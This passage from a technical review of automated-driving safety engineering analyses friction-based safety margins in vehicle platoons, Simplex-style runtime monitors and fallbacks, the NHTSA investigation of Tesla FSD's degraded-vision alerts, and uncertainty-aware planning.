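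Groß and colleagues defend the patterns by arguing that always assuming the worst case would make performance unacceptable, especially in low-risk situations. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* goes further and claims that very strict worst-case assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost.

Their example supports only the weaker claim. A platoon that assumes a friction of 1.1 for the leader still works, with a longer gap, and all four patterns shortened the average gap in simulation. The case is much stronger for the follower's own friction. Groß and colleagues set the physical minimum at 0.1, and a follower that always assumed this value would need 204 metres to brake from 20 m/s. It would have to stay about 185 metres behind a leader that can brake with a friction of 1.1, before adding reaction time, which is too far for a platoon.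 With selectors for both frictions on the wet road, each at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the gap would be about 18 metres.

Schneider and colleagues point out that human drivers often break the RSS distance rules in ordinary traffic, so a car that follows them with fixed parameters may drive too cautiously without necessarily being safer. They propose adjusting the parameters to the current risk instead.

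Aviation doesn't design for every conceivable extreme either. The FAA circular limits the severity of the external conditions that designers must consider to what certification standards and precedent have established. It also allows minor failures to be far more probable than catastrophic ones, so aviation already ties acceptable risk to possible harm. But designers classify each failure condition during development, whereas an adaptive pattern changes its threshold while the vehicle is moving.

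The objection therefore shows that designers should not use the whole saving, but not that every margin has to stay at the worst case. They could add a fixed reserve to the selected value, for example 3 of the 6.6 metres, to cover problems that u leaves out. Designers cannot calculate how large a reserve for unforeseen conditions should be, and the same is true of the margin that a worst-case assumption provides by accident.

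The FAA circular also notes that designers usually need to combine two or more fail-safe principles. Schneider and colleagues similarly want automotive systems to rely on other, redundant channels for safety, because engineers lack strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended. In such a design, a margin selector can shorten the gap in ordinary driving, while a simple emergency-braking function that uses a directly measured distance remains in place in case the selected value is wrong.

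## What the four patterns gained in a simulated vehicle platoon

Groß and colleagues calculated how much each of their four patterns shortened the following distance in the two-vehicle platoon. The best pattern reduced the average gap by 4.3 metres. That figure depends heavily on how accurate they assumed the friction estimate to be.

### The formula and the simulated roads

Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, the required gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, or zero if the result is negative. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that this gap prevents a collision even in the worst case it allows for, where the follower reacts late and brakes less hard than the leader. Once the leader is slower than the follower, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is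 enough to check that some gap remains at that point.

In the simulation, both vehicles drive at the same speed v. The table gives the size of each term at 70 km/h for a follower that accelerates at a = 2 m/s² and then brakes at b_F = 6.4 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Reaction time ρ = 0.1 s | ρ = 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance at constant speed during the reaction time | 1.9 m | 15.6 m |
| aρ²/2 | Extra distance from accelerating | 0.0 m | 0.6 m |
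| (v + aρ)²/(2b_F) | Follower's braking distance | 30.1 m | 34.5 m |
| −v²/(2gμ) | Leader's braking distance at the worst-case friction of 1.1 | −17.5 m | −17.5 m |
| d_safe | Required gap | 14.5 m | 33.2 m |

Only the last term contains the leader's friction μ. If the leader brakes harder than the limit in this term, the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking limits, possibly with different values for wet roads, snow and ice. A runtime friction estimate extends this idea by adjusting the leader's limit continuously.

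Groß and colleagues simulated speeds between 60 and 80 km/h, in line with German speed limits for commercial vehicles. They assumed 300 days a year of dry weather, 100 of light rain, 60 of snow, and 5 of heavy or freezing rain. The corresponding mean frictions are 0.80, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.14, with intermediate values in steps of 0.05.

In each situation, the true friction follows a normal distribution around the mean, cut off at 0.1 and 1.1. The standard deviation falls from 0.075 on ice to 0.02 on a perfect road. A human supervises the vehicle half the time, which loosens the adaptive patterns' threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

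### How much distance each pattern saved

| Design | Average friction assumed for the leader | Average gap, ρ = 0.1 s | Average gap, ρ = 0.8 s | Saving at either reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.100 | 14.670 m | 33.350 m | – |
| Static estimate | 1.060 | 13.727 m | 32.407 m | 0.943 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.011 | 12.649 m | 31.329 m | 2.021 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.000 | 12.305 m | 30.985 m | 2.365 m |
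| Safety margin selector | 0.922 | 10.638 m | 29.318 m | 4.032 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.913 | 10.364 m | 29.044 m | 4.306 m |

The paper reports that the gap shrinks by about 29% at the shorter reaction time and 13% at the longer one. The reduction is 4.306 metres in both cases. It is a smaller percentage at the longer reaction time because that adds 18.68 metres to every gap in the table.

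Using a distribution accounts for almost half of the best pattern's saving. Allowing for errors with one fixed figure saves 0.94 metres compared with the worst case, and estimating the uncertainty of a single value at runtime saves another 1.08 metres. Passing on the whole distribution saves a further 2.01 metres, while the adaptive threshold saves only 0.27 metres more.

Groß and colleagues suggest that the 13% reduction could raise road capacity by about the same amount. The increase would be smaller for lorries, because the vehicles themselves take up road. About 10% more lorries would fit on the same stretch if each were 16 metres long, one of the lengths simulated in *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023).

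The averages also hide large differences between roads. A simplified calculation with only the four main road conditions reproduces the savings of both selectors to within 2%. It assumes that the constant threshold, which the paper does not state, is 10⁻⁶, and that the standard deviation falls to 0.02 only at a friction of 1.1, which makes it about 0.037 on dry asphalt. If it were already 0.02 on dry asphalt, the selector would save 5.8 metres instead of the published 4.0.

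In this calculation, the selector with a constant threshold saves 2.2 metres on dry asphalt, 4.9 on wet asphalt and 10.4 on snow. Snow and ice, where friction is hardest to estimate, make up 14% of the simulated weather but account for almost 40% of the average saving.

### Why the adaptive threshold adds so little

The paper's conclusion emphasises that a system can accept more or less uncertainty depending on the risk of the situation. But in the paper's results, adjusting for risk contributes about 0.3 metres, because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. In the earlier wet-road example, a threshold ten times as strict raised the selected friction by only 0.02.

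The 0.3 metres come from allowing more uncertainty on average, not from adapting the threshold. With supervision half of the time, the adaptive patterns allow an average uncertainty of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the constant threshold. In the simplified calculation, a threshold fixed at that average saves 4.5 metres, slightly more than the adaptive selector's 4.4 metres. Adapting the threshold is worthwhile only if errors do less harm under supervision, which is doubtful in a platoon.

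Heavier tails in the error distribution would change the results far more than any choice of pattern. The next table repeats the calculation with two heavier-tailed distributions. In the second row, one estimate in a thousand comes from a normal distribution with three times the usual standard deviation, perhaps because the camera misread the road surface. The last row uses Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the usual standard deviation.

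| Distribution of the friction errors | Saving with a constant threshold | Saving with an adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.1 m | 4.4 m |
| Normal, but one in a thousand has triple the spread | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |
| Student's t | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |

With one bad estimate in a thousand, the benefit of the adaptive threshold roughly doubles, but the selector loses most of its advantage over the worst case. These rows assume that the selector accounts for the heavier tail. If it kept using the normal distribution, it would still save about 4 metres, but it would exceed its threshold many times over.

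### Sensitivity to accuracy and threshold

Groß and colleagues also varied the standard deviation and the threshold for several fixed friction values. With a mean friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case. The worst-case value of 1.1 is only two standard deviations above the mean, and the formula requires more than four for a strict threshold.

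Groß and colleagues found that the threshold hardly matters when the estimator is very accurate and matters more when it is less accurate. They rightly conclude that adaptive thresholds are most useful with less accurate estimators. On a wet road at 20 m/s, for example, a selector with a standard deviation of 0.02 saves 9.2 metres at a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 9.6 metres at 10⁻⁵. With a standard deviation of 0.08, it saves 1.4 and 2.2 metres. In this example, however, improving the estimator gains about nine times as much as loosening the threshold.

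The selector also responded more flexibly to changes in the threshold than the supervisor, whose output jumps between the estimate and the worst case.

### Assumptions behind the savings

The most important assumption is that the estimator's uncertainty values are exactly correct. The simulation calculates u from the same normal distribution that defines the true friction. An overconfident estimator would shorten the gap further, and this would appear in the results as an improvement.

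The simulation cannot reveal such a mistake, because it calculates required gaps without simulating braking or counting collisions. The threshold fixes how often the assumed friction may be too low, so the table compares performance at a safety level that Groß and colleagues assumed. The table provides no evidence that a real platoon would reach that level.

The follower's braking is another gap in the description. The paper lists its acceleration and reaction times but not its guaranteed deceleration. The two worst-case gaps imply an effective value of about 6.4 m/s², if speeds of 60, 70 and 80 km/h are equally common. There are two ways to read this figure:

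- It may be a constant. The follower would then brake at 6.4 m/s² even on snow, where a friction of 0.41 allows only 4.0 m/s².
- It may be an average over all roads. The simulated weather gives almost exactly 6.4 m/s² if the follower can always use the mean friction of its road. The simulation would then assume that the follower knows its own friction perfectly.

The second reading seems more likely. With constant braking, the formula would give a negative gap on ice at the short reaction time. Rounding that gap up to zero would make the savings at the two reaction times differ by several centimetres, but they agree to the millimetre. Constant braking would still be possible if the program did not round negative gaps.

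How hard the follower can brake affects the percentage savings but not the savings in metres. If the follower were a lorry that could brake at only 5 m/s², the worst-case gap at the short reaction time would be about 23 metres, and the best pattern would shorten it by 18% instead of 29%.

The weather frequencies are a smaller problem. They add up to 465 days, which is possible in one year if a day can count as both dry and rainy. If 200 days were dry instead of 300, the selector's average saving would rise from about 4.1 to 4.6 metres.

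The worst case may also be too mild. A friction coefficient of 1.1 lets the leader brake at 10.8 m/s², but Mair and Althoff assume that an unknown vehicle can brake at up to 12 m/s². Using their figure would lengthen the average worst-case gap by 1.8 metres. They also allow for slopes. A 6% uphill gradient adds about 0.6 m/s² to the leader's deceleration, as much as raising the friction coefficient by 0.06.

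Their protocol could also shorten the gap. Each vehicle sends its braking limit to the one behind it, and the follower assumes the worst case until it receives this information. In the formula of Groß and colleagues, knowing that the leader is a lorry limited to 6 m/s² would shorten the gap by about 14 metres, more than three times as much as the best pattern. If the leader is a car that can brake at 10 m/s², the gap would shrink by only 1.4 metres. The two approaches can be combined, since a known brake limit helps most on dry roads and a friction estimate helps most on slippery ones.

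Differences between vehicles matter as much as the road. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), which simulates closely spaced platoons, identifies differences in tyre grip and braking systems as the critical safety limit.

### How well friction can be estimated

Nobody seems to have repeated the platoon comparison with a real friction estimator, but later studies of friction estimation show whether the assumed accuracy is realistic.

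*Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to predict grip and its uncertainty, using camera images and grip readings from 1,538 kilometres of driving in Finland. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.058 to 0.088 on test data from the same set of drives, and from 0.089 to 0.138 on three separate drives in snow or slush. The platoon simulation assumes a typical error of at most 0.075.

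In the simplified calculation, errors with a standard deviation of 0.058 on every road reduce the selector's saving from 4.1 to 2.7 metres. With 0.10, a typical value for the separate drives, the saving falls to 0.7 metres. Both figures still assume that the errors are normally distributed and that the estimator's accuracy is known.

The Finnish data cast doubt on both assumptions. An ensemble of five networks produced intervals that should have contained 90% of the grip readings but contained only 79.6%. About 10% of readings were above the interval instead of 5%, and underestimating a leader's friction is the dangerous error. Intervals from a method that predicts the two limits directly contained 90.2% of readings. But on the drive in wet and slushy conditions, only 72% of readings were above that method's lower limit, instead of the intended 95%.

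Large errors were also far more common than a normal distribution would predict. The ensemble's 90% interval was on average less than 0.04 wide, yet about 1% of the readings were at least 0.13 below its lower limit. For a normal distribution with an interval of average width, that is more than ten standard deviations from the mean. The comparison is rough because some intervals were wider than average, but such errors would be practically impossible if errors were normally distributed, as the simulation assumed.

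The most reliable method in the study first classifies the road surface as dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy, then uses the range of grip values recorded for that surface. Measured grip was at or above the method's lower limit in at least 88% of readings on every drive, but its intervals averaged 0.20 in width, about five times as wide as the ensemble's. Maanpää and colleagues call the upper limit less critical because they were concerned with a car's own braking, but the upper limit is the one that matters for the leader of a platoon.

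These errors are relative to an optical road sensor, not a tyre's grip. Maanpää and colleagues put the sensor's own accuracy at about 0.1, so a test against it cannot show that an estimate is accurate to a few hundredths. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) measured friction more directly, by pulling the vehicle with a force gauge until it slipped. It repeated this 45 times, but on tile, cardboard and acrylic.

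A car can also estimate friction from its own motion, without a camera, but this generally works only near the limit of grip, when the tyres begin to slip (Ojala, 2026, *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*). In Ojala's simulation, eight versions of common online estimators had typical errors between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the car accelerated, braked and steered hard to make friction observable. The four simplest versions were also badly overconfident. Their intervals should have contained the true friction 68% of the time but did so only 8% to 38% of the time.

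A platoon cruising at constant speed would give such an estimator even less information. Ojala reduced the error to 0.087 by processing the whole drive afterwards. That estimate comes too late for the car that recorded the data, but it could help other cars if they shared friction maps. He has not yet tested the method on real roads.

The closest later design comes from a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, *Road Friction Aware Adaptive Cruise Control using Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Crnic and Koutsoftas, 2025). It simulates a cruise controller that uses an upper friction limit for the vehicle ahead and a lower one for its own car, which corrects the one-sided treatment in the platoon simulation. The limits widen with distance, for example from ±0.1 at the car to ±0.3 far ahead, but they are not tied to a stated probability of error.

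The thesis also caps the leader's braking at what a human driver would normally use, typically 2 to 4 m/s². With a cap of 4 m/s², the upper friction limit has no effect unless it is below about 0.41. On most roads, the controller would therefore allow for leader braking of at most 4 m/s², half that of an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

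## Switching to a fallback or handing control to a person

Where no usable worst-case value exists, as in pedestrian detection, the designer can instead have the vehicle switch to a simpler program, perform a fixed manoeuvre such as a controlled stop, or hand control to a human driver.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs descend from Simplex, which Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on upgrading control systems while they run. Simplex has four parts:

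- a main function that performs well but that engineers cannot fully verify;
- a simpler fallback that they can verify;
- a monitor that looks for signs that the main function is about to make the system unsafe;
- a switch that then gives control to the fallback.

The main function can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided the monitor switches to the fallback early enough for it to handle the situation. Runtime assurance generalises this idea to designs with several monitors or fallbacks. The system can also switch when an uncertainty estimate u exceeds the acceptable level.

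Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, citing Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its monitor can compare the predicted flight path with a terrain map. A perception monitor has no comparable way to calculate that a detector has just missed a pedestrian, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

### What the monitor observes

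A monitor can check the main function's inputs, but it then needs enough information about that function to recognise inputs that the function will handle badly. Checking that pixel values lie in the normal range is easy, but this check will pass an ordinary-looking image that the detector gets wrong.

A monitor on the outputs needs only a definition of a safe output. For a steering command, this could be a maximum angle. The definition is much harder for a pedestrian detector, because whether an empty list is safe depends on whether there are pedestrians on the road. Fenn and colleagues add that a learned function on fast, specialised hardware may get out of sync with a slower monitor, which would then compare the wrong pairs of values.

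The monitor can also have its own sensor, such as one that measures visibility for a detector trained only on clear images. This works for conditions that engineers already know to be harmful. Jha, Rushby and Shankar objected in 2020 that the main system's perception will always be better equipped than the monitor's, and proposed that monitors use the same input channels as the main system. Their objection applies strongly to a monitor that has to find pedestrians with a cheaper camera, but only weakly to one that just has to measure fog. Sharing a camera also means that one dirty lens can make both the monitor and the main system fail.

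### Dividing the assurance demands

Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level (DAL), from E up to A, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. A learned function that works alone must meet the full demands of its task. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine such a function's failure rate or demonstrate its assurance.

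Simplex seems to offer a way out. For conventional software, current practice allows a main function at level C if the monitor and the fallback are at level A. For a learned main function, Fenn and colleagues list three conditions:

1. The learned function still has to reach at least level C, and designers can claim the reduction only once. If they have already used a backup elsewhere in the aircraft to justify level C, a second monitor cannot lower the demand further.
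2. The monitor has to detect every failure condition of the learned function correctly, in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think engineers could meet the third condition by isolating the parts from each other, but they doubt that the other two are feasible. Existing monitors are far from meeting the second. In the runway experiment described earlier, three monitors together caught only 48% of the detector's errors on ordinary images, so a fallback could not have acted on the rest.

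They also point out that many monitors are themselves learned models, and that familiar-looking inputs the model gets wrong are hard to catch because nobody knows in advance what those inputs look like. If the decision to switch has to weigh several uncertain signals, the decision logic may itself need machine learning. Assuring the monitor and switch would then be at least as hard as assuring the function they protect.

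Even routine software shared by the detector and its monitor can undermine the division between them. If the monitor receives images only after the detector's software has resized and brightened them, an error in that step could mislead both. Engineers would therefore have to develop that step to the same standard as the monitor.

Fenn and colleagues discuss a drone collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for most situations and a lookup table where the networks do poorly. The table has to be correct and could, in principle, do the whole job, but the networks are worth having because they need much less memory and power. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, so a fallback for perception will usually do less than the main function. This is acceptable only if the vehicle seldom needs the fallback or can operate safely with reduced perception.

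### One switching decision at 100 km/h

A fallback that can stop the car is useful only if it gets control early enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when low sun blinds its camera. The last clear image showed 150 metres of free road. Something could be standing just beyond that, so the car has to stop within 150 metres, assuming nothing moves into this stretch later.

If the fallback brakes at b = 6 m/s², the braking distance v²/(2b) is 64 metres. With D for the free road, the longest delay the car can afford before full braking is

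t_max = (D − v²/(2b)) / v = (150 − 64) / 27.8 = 3.1 seconds

If the monitor takes 1 second to detect the glare, the switch takes 0.2 seconds to transfer control and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up force, the car travels 42 metres in those 1.5 seconds and stops with 44 metres to spare. For the car to stop in time, the fallback must take over within 2.8 seconds of the start of the glare, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up force.

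In the next table, a driver takes over instead of the automatic fallback. The monitor still takes 1 second, and the driver's reaction times of 1.5, 3 and 5 seconds are illustrative.

| Who brakes | Delay from glare to full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 1.5 s | Stops with 44 m to spare |
| Attentive driver | 2.8 s | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| Driver who is looking away | 4.3 s | Reaches the end of the free road at 72 km/h |
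| Driver absorbed in something else | 6.3 s | Reaches the end of the free road at 100 km/h |

A slow monitor can use up the available time by itself. A monitor using the four-second window of images described earlier takes 3 seconds to detect a moderate change. Even with automatic braking, the total delay would be 3.5 seconds, and the car would still be moving at 42 km/h when it reached the end of the free road.

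A faster monitor tends to raise more false alarms. The two feature-space monitors compared earlier wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images, and a car that switched at every alarm could hardly use its main function. The system can instead wait for five alarms in a row before switching. If false alarms were independent, it would then switch unnecessarily about once every 31 hours.

Five frames take only 0.17 seconds, but the monitor has to flag five degraded images in a row. The better of the two feature-space monitors flagged 64% of images with light fog. At that rate, a run of five flags takes 0.8 seconds on average, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 21 metres. Both estimates are too favourable, because false alarms and misses tend to come in runs.

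### A test of early and late detection

Tsai and Hariri show in simulation how much early detection matters. Their car must pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They inject faults into the high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint. Their monitor predicts a command's effects several steps ahead. If the prediction breaks a driving-safety or mission rule, the monitor replaces the command with a cautious one, such as slowing down in lane.

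They ran each method 108 times:

| Monitor | Faults detected | Fallback actions per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 0% | 1.4 | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked against the current state | 41% | 30.3 | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, checked against predicted states | 59% | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults and used its fallback 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. By the time a rule was visibly broken, it was often too late for the fallback to save the mission. Looking further ahead also helped within the proposed method. Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the share of completed missions from 52% to 72% and reduced fallback use from 17 times per run to 5.

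The comparison with Simplex is less fair than it looks. Its monitor had a detection rate of zero because it had no rules about checkpoints or fuel to enforce.

In all 30 failed runs that the paper analyses, the fallback acted but was not enough. Of these, 24 ended in a driving-safety failure, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining weakness is mainly in recovery. That seems right for most of the runs, but in 9 the monitor detected the mission problem late or not at all.

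In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked, with no clear trend. All the completion rates in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, too few to choose a setting by. The faults were also in commands, so the 73% is not direct evidence about errors in perception.

### Slowing down before stopping

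Stopping is a drastic response, and on a motorway in fog it creates a danger from the traffic behind. Graded designs therefore start with milder responses. Slowing down is especially useful because it leaves more time for any further response. The table repeats the earlier calculation for other speeds and for a shorter viewing distance, as in fog.

| Speed | Braking distance | Longest delay with 150 m of free road | Longest delay with 100 m |
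|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 64 m | 3.1 s | 1.3 s |
| 80 km/h | 41 m | 4.9 s | 2.6 s |
| 60 km/h | 23 m | 7.6 s | 4.6 s |

With 100 metres of free road, even the automatic fallback, with its 1.5-second delay, is too slow at 100 km/h, but at 80 km/h it has more than a second to spare. With 150 metres, the driver who was looking away could stop in time at 80 km/h, and the most distracted driver at 60 km/h.

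The car has to slow down before it loses its view, so this mild response needs a lower threshold than a drastic one. For example, a car could slow down when u exceeds 1%, switch to its fallback at 5% and stop if the fallback also becomes doubtful. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, but each one delays the car only slightly. A longer gap to the vehicle ahead also gives the car more time to respond. At 100 km/h, the gap has to grow by about 28 metres for every extra second of delay it must cover.

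The Connected Dependability Cage, an architecture Aslam and colleagues published in April 2026, orders its responses similarly. Several different learned models process the camera and lidar data in parallel. If one model's output for an object near the car conflicts with the others', the system excludes that model and continues with the rest. If the scene looks unfamiliar, the system switches to a lidar path that has no learned parts and either drives on with restrictions or stops. A remote operator handles whatever the car cannot resolve, and can change the driving mode, trigger a stop, steer the car or send someone to it.

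The design compares the models only within a safe zone, whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. The zone includes an extra tolerance in normal driving, but in a degraded mode, for example with a lower top speed, the design uses only the inner part needed to prevent a collision.

The team tested the comparison in a car park by putting a box with a poster of a car on it in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible with a box on the road, but with only two models the system could not determine which one was right.

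A third model would allow a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong. If two camera models miss a pedestrian in dark clothes and the lidar model detects the person, the vote would exclude the lidar model. Voting suits decisions about an object's class, but when the models disagree about whether an object exists, one credible detection should be enough to make the car slow down.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors in two staged scenes in a car park and gave no error rates. That is not enough to support their broad conclusion that the tests show the monitors are effective in real-world scenarios. They also tested each monitor separately, used the same safe zone for all driving modes and left the graded sequence as a whole for future work.

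### Returning to the main function

A system that returns to its main function as soon as the alarm ends may switch back and forth. If u varies between 4% and 6% in light fog, a system with a single threshold of 5% switches every time u crosses it. An uncertainty wrapper makes this worse because its estimate jumps when the input moves from one leaf of its decision tree to another.

Each switch carries a risk. If the main function places the vehicle ahead at 40 metres and the fallback places it at 38 in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, a tracker could compute a closing speed of 60 m/s and trigger hard braking. Fenn and colleagues note that a fallback often only approximates the main function's values or timing, so the switching behaviour may itself need a safety requirement. Engineers may also learn where to switch only while developing the learned function, which is done with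 less rigour than the monitor requires.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. The system could leave the main function when u exceeds 5% and return only after u has stayed below 2% for ten seconds. In the example of light fog, it would then switch only once. The drawbacks are that the car uses its fallback for longer and that testers have to cover more cases, because either function can be active at the same u of 4%.

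In the Dependability Cage, after an operator has taken responsibility, control returns to the vehicle only when the operator confirms it. This prevents rapid switching, but a car may have to wait for a free operator, and fog across a whole city would affect many cars at once.

### A warning to the driver as the fallback

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the fallback, and the system often warns the driver instead of switching automatically. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether such a warning works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

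NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes that together caused one death and one injury. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency decides what to do.

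In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants like dust, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 100 km/h, an alert one second before impact comes 28 metres from the obstacle, so an attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hit it before touching the brake.

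Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though that does not mean it would have prevented them. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

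These findings concern individual crashes, and it is still only an allegation that the system has a safety defect. The nine crashes also don't give a failure rate, because the documents do not show how often the system warned drivers in time. The true number of crashes may be higher, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents.

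The agency's later questions closely match the parts of a switching decision. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, it asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, how long after detection the alert is given, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. For this request, the agency counts a crash if FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a handover at the last moment does not remove the crash from the count.

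NHTSA also asks for the training data, classification thresholds and numbers of missed and false detections for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls its vision failsafe. This request suggests that the monitor is itself a learned model, the kind that Fenn and colleagues find hard to assure. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

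Even a good monitor achieves little if drivers overlook its warning. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. The agency also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA does not quote the document in the letter, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

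Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of the 24 until 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and the radar document. The answers about time intervals were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

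## Carrying uncertainty into planning and control

A system that switches to a fallback whenever perception is too uncertain responds the same way whether the uncertain object is a pedestrian in the lane or a bin on the far pavement. If the planner receives the uncertainty estimate, it can choose an action based on how each possibility would affect the car's path. This allows milder and more specific responses, but it needs more computation and is harder to verify.

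### One decision about a possible pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when its detector reports a 30% probability that a pedestrian is in the lane 25 metres ahead. After one second, closer images will show whether the pedestrian is there. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and can then slow the car at up to 8 m/s². If they are already applied, full braking is immediate.

Suppose a detector assigns a 30% probability to a pedestrian being ahead. A system with a fixed threshold of 50% discards the detection, and the car keeps its speed. If the threshold is 20%, the system treats the pedestrian as certain and the car brakes hard. A planner that receives the probability itself can also consider braking gently, at 3 m/s², until later images show whether a pedestrian is there.

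| Action in the first second | If someone is there | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Car hits the person at 33 km/h | No delay |
| Brake gently | Car stops 3 m short | 0.2 s lost |
| Brake hard | Car stops 9 m short | 0.9 s lost, and a risk of being hit from behind |

Gentle braking removes a 30% chance of hitting someone and adds an expected delay of about a tenth of a second. Hard braking is better only if the distance estimate could be wrong by more than 3 metres.

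Choosing by expected harm and delay does not do away with thresholds. With probability p, harm H and delay D in the same unit, slowing down is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

Even if hitting a person counted as only 100,000 seconds of delay, a little over a day, gentle braking would be worthwhile at any probability above about two in a million. Testing a detector can't establish probabilities that small without millions of cases, and the delays from slowing down for every faint detection would add up.

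The calculation also needs a probability, but u is an upper bound. Using the bound is cautious when braking causes only delay. But if hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, overstating the risk ahead can make the planner brake hard for a pedestrian who is probably not there, creating a real danger behind the car.

### Requiring safety in every credible world

*PURSS* (2020), by Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues, extends the RSS driving rules, which assume a fully known situation. It replaces the single description of the situation with an imprecise world model, a set of descriptions that should contain the true one at a stated confidence level. The car may take only actions that are safe in every description in the set.

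Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* explains how to build the set of possible worlds. A distance becomes an interval, which a conformal method could supply, and an uncertain class becomes a broader one that covers all the candidates. In the example, the set contains one world with a pedestrian and one without. Keeping speed is safe only if there is no pedestrian, so the car has to brake.

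Some perception errors do not matter under this rule. If the system perceives a standing pedestrian as walking at 0.1 m/s, the safe actions may be the same. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how testers can use this by computing the safe actions for the perceived world and a reference world, then comparing the two sets. Testers don't need to know how the planner chooses its actions, as long as the planner follows the RSS rules.

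Czarnecki sets different error levels for different questions. The system must detect anything blocking the lane, and locate it to within 5 centimetres, at an error level of 10⁻⁹ all the time. It must tell whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a stationary object at a level of only 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time. When it cannot tell which it is at the required level, it has to act in a way that is safe in either case.

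Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the stricter level, since a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99.9% confidence requires about 6.9 billion independent error-free cases. In the same slides, which predate the PURSS paper, Czarnecki concludes that engineers cannot assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. He considers machine learning useful for reducing risk further ahead, where there is time to correct a wrong estimate.

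The set also has no weights, so a pedestrian in the set with a probability of 30% restricts the car as much as one with a probability of 0.1%. There may be no action that is safe in every world, for example when one has a pedestrian just ahead and another has a lorry close behind. Groß and colleagues object that the PURSS proposal lacks an architecture for implementing it and does not examine whether its assumptions are feasible or how much it reduces performance.

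### Estimating accident risk from the situation

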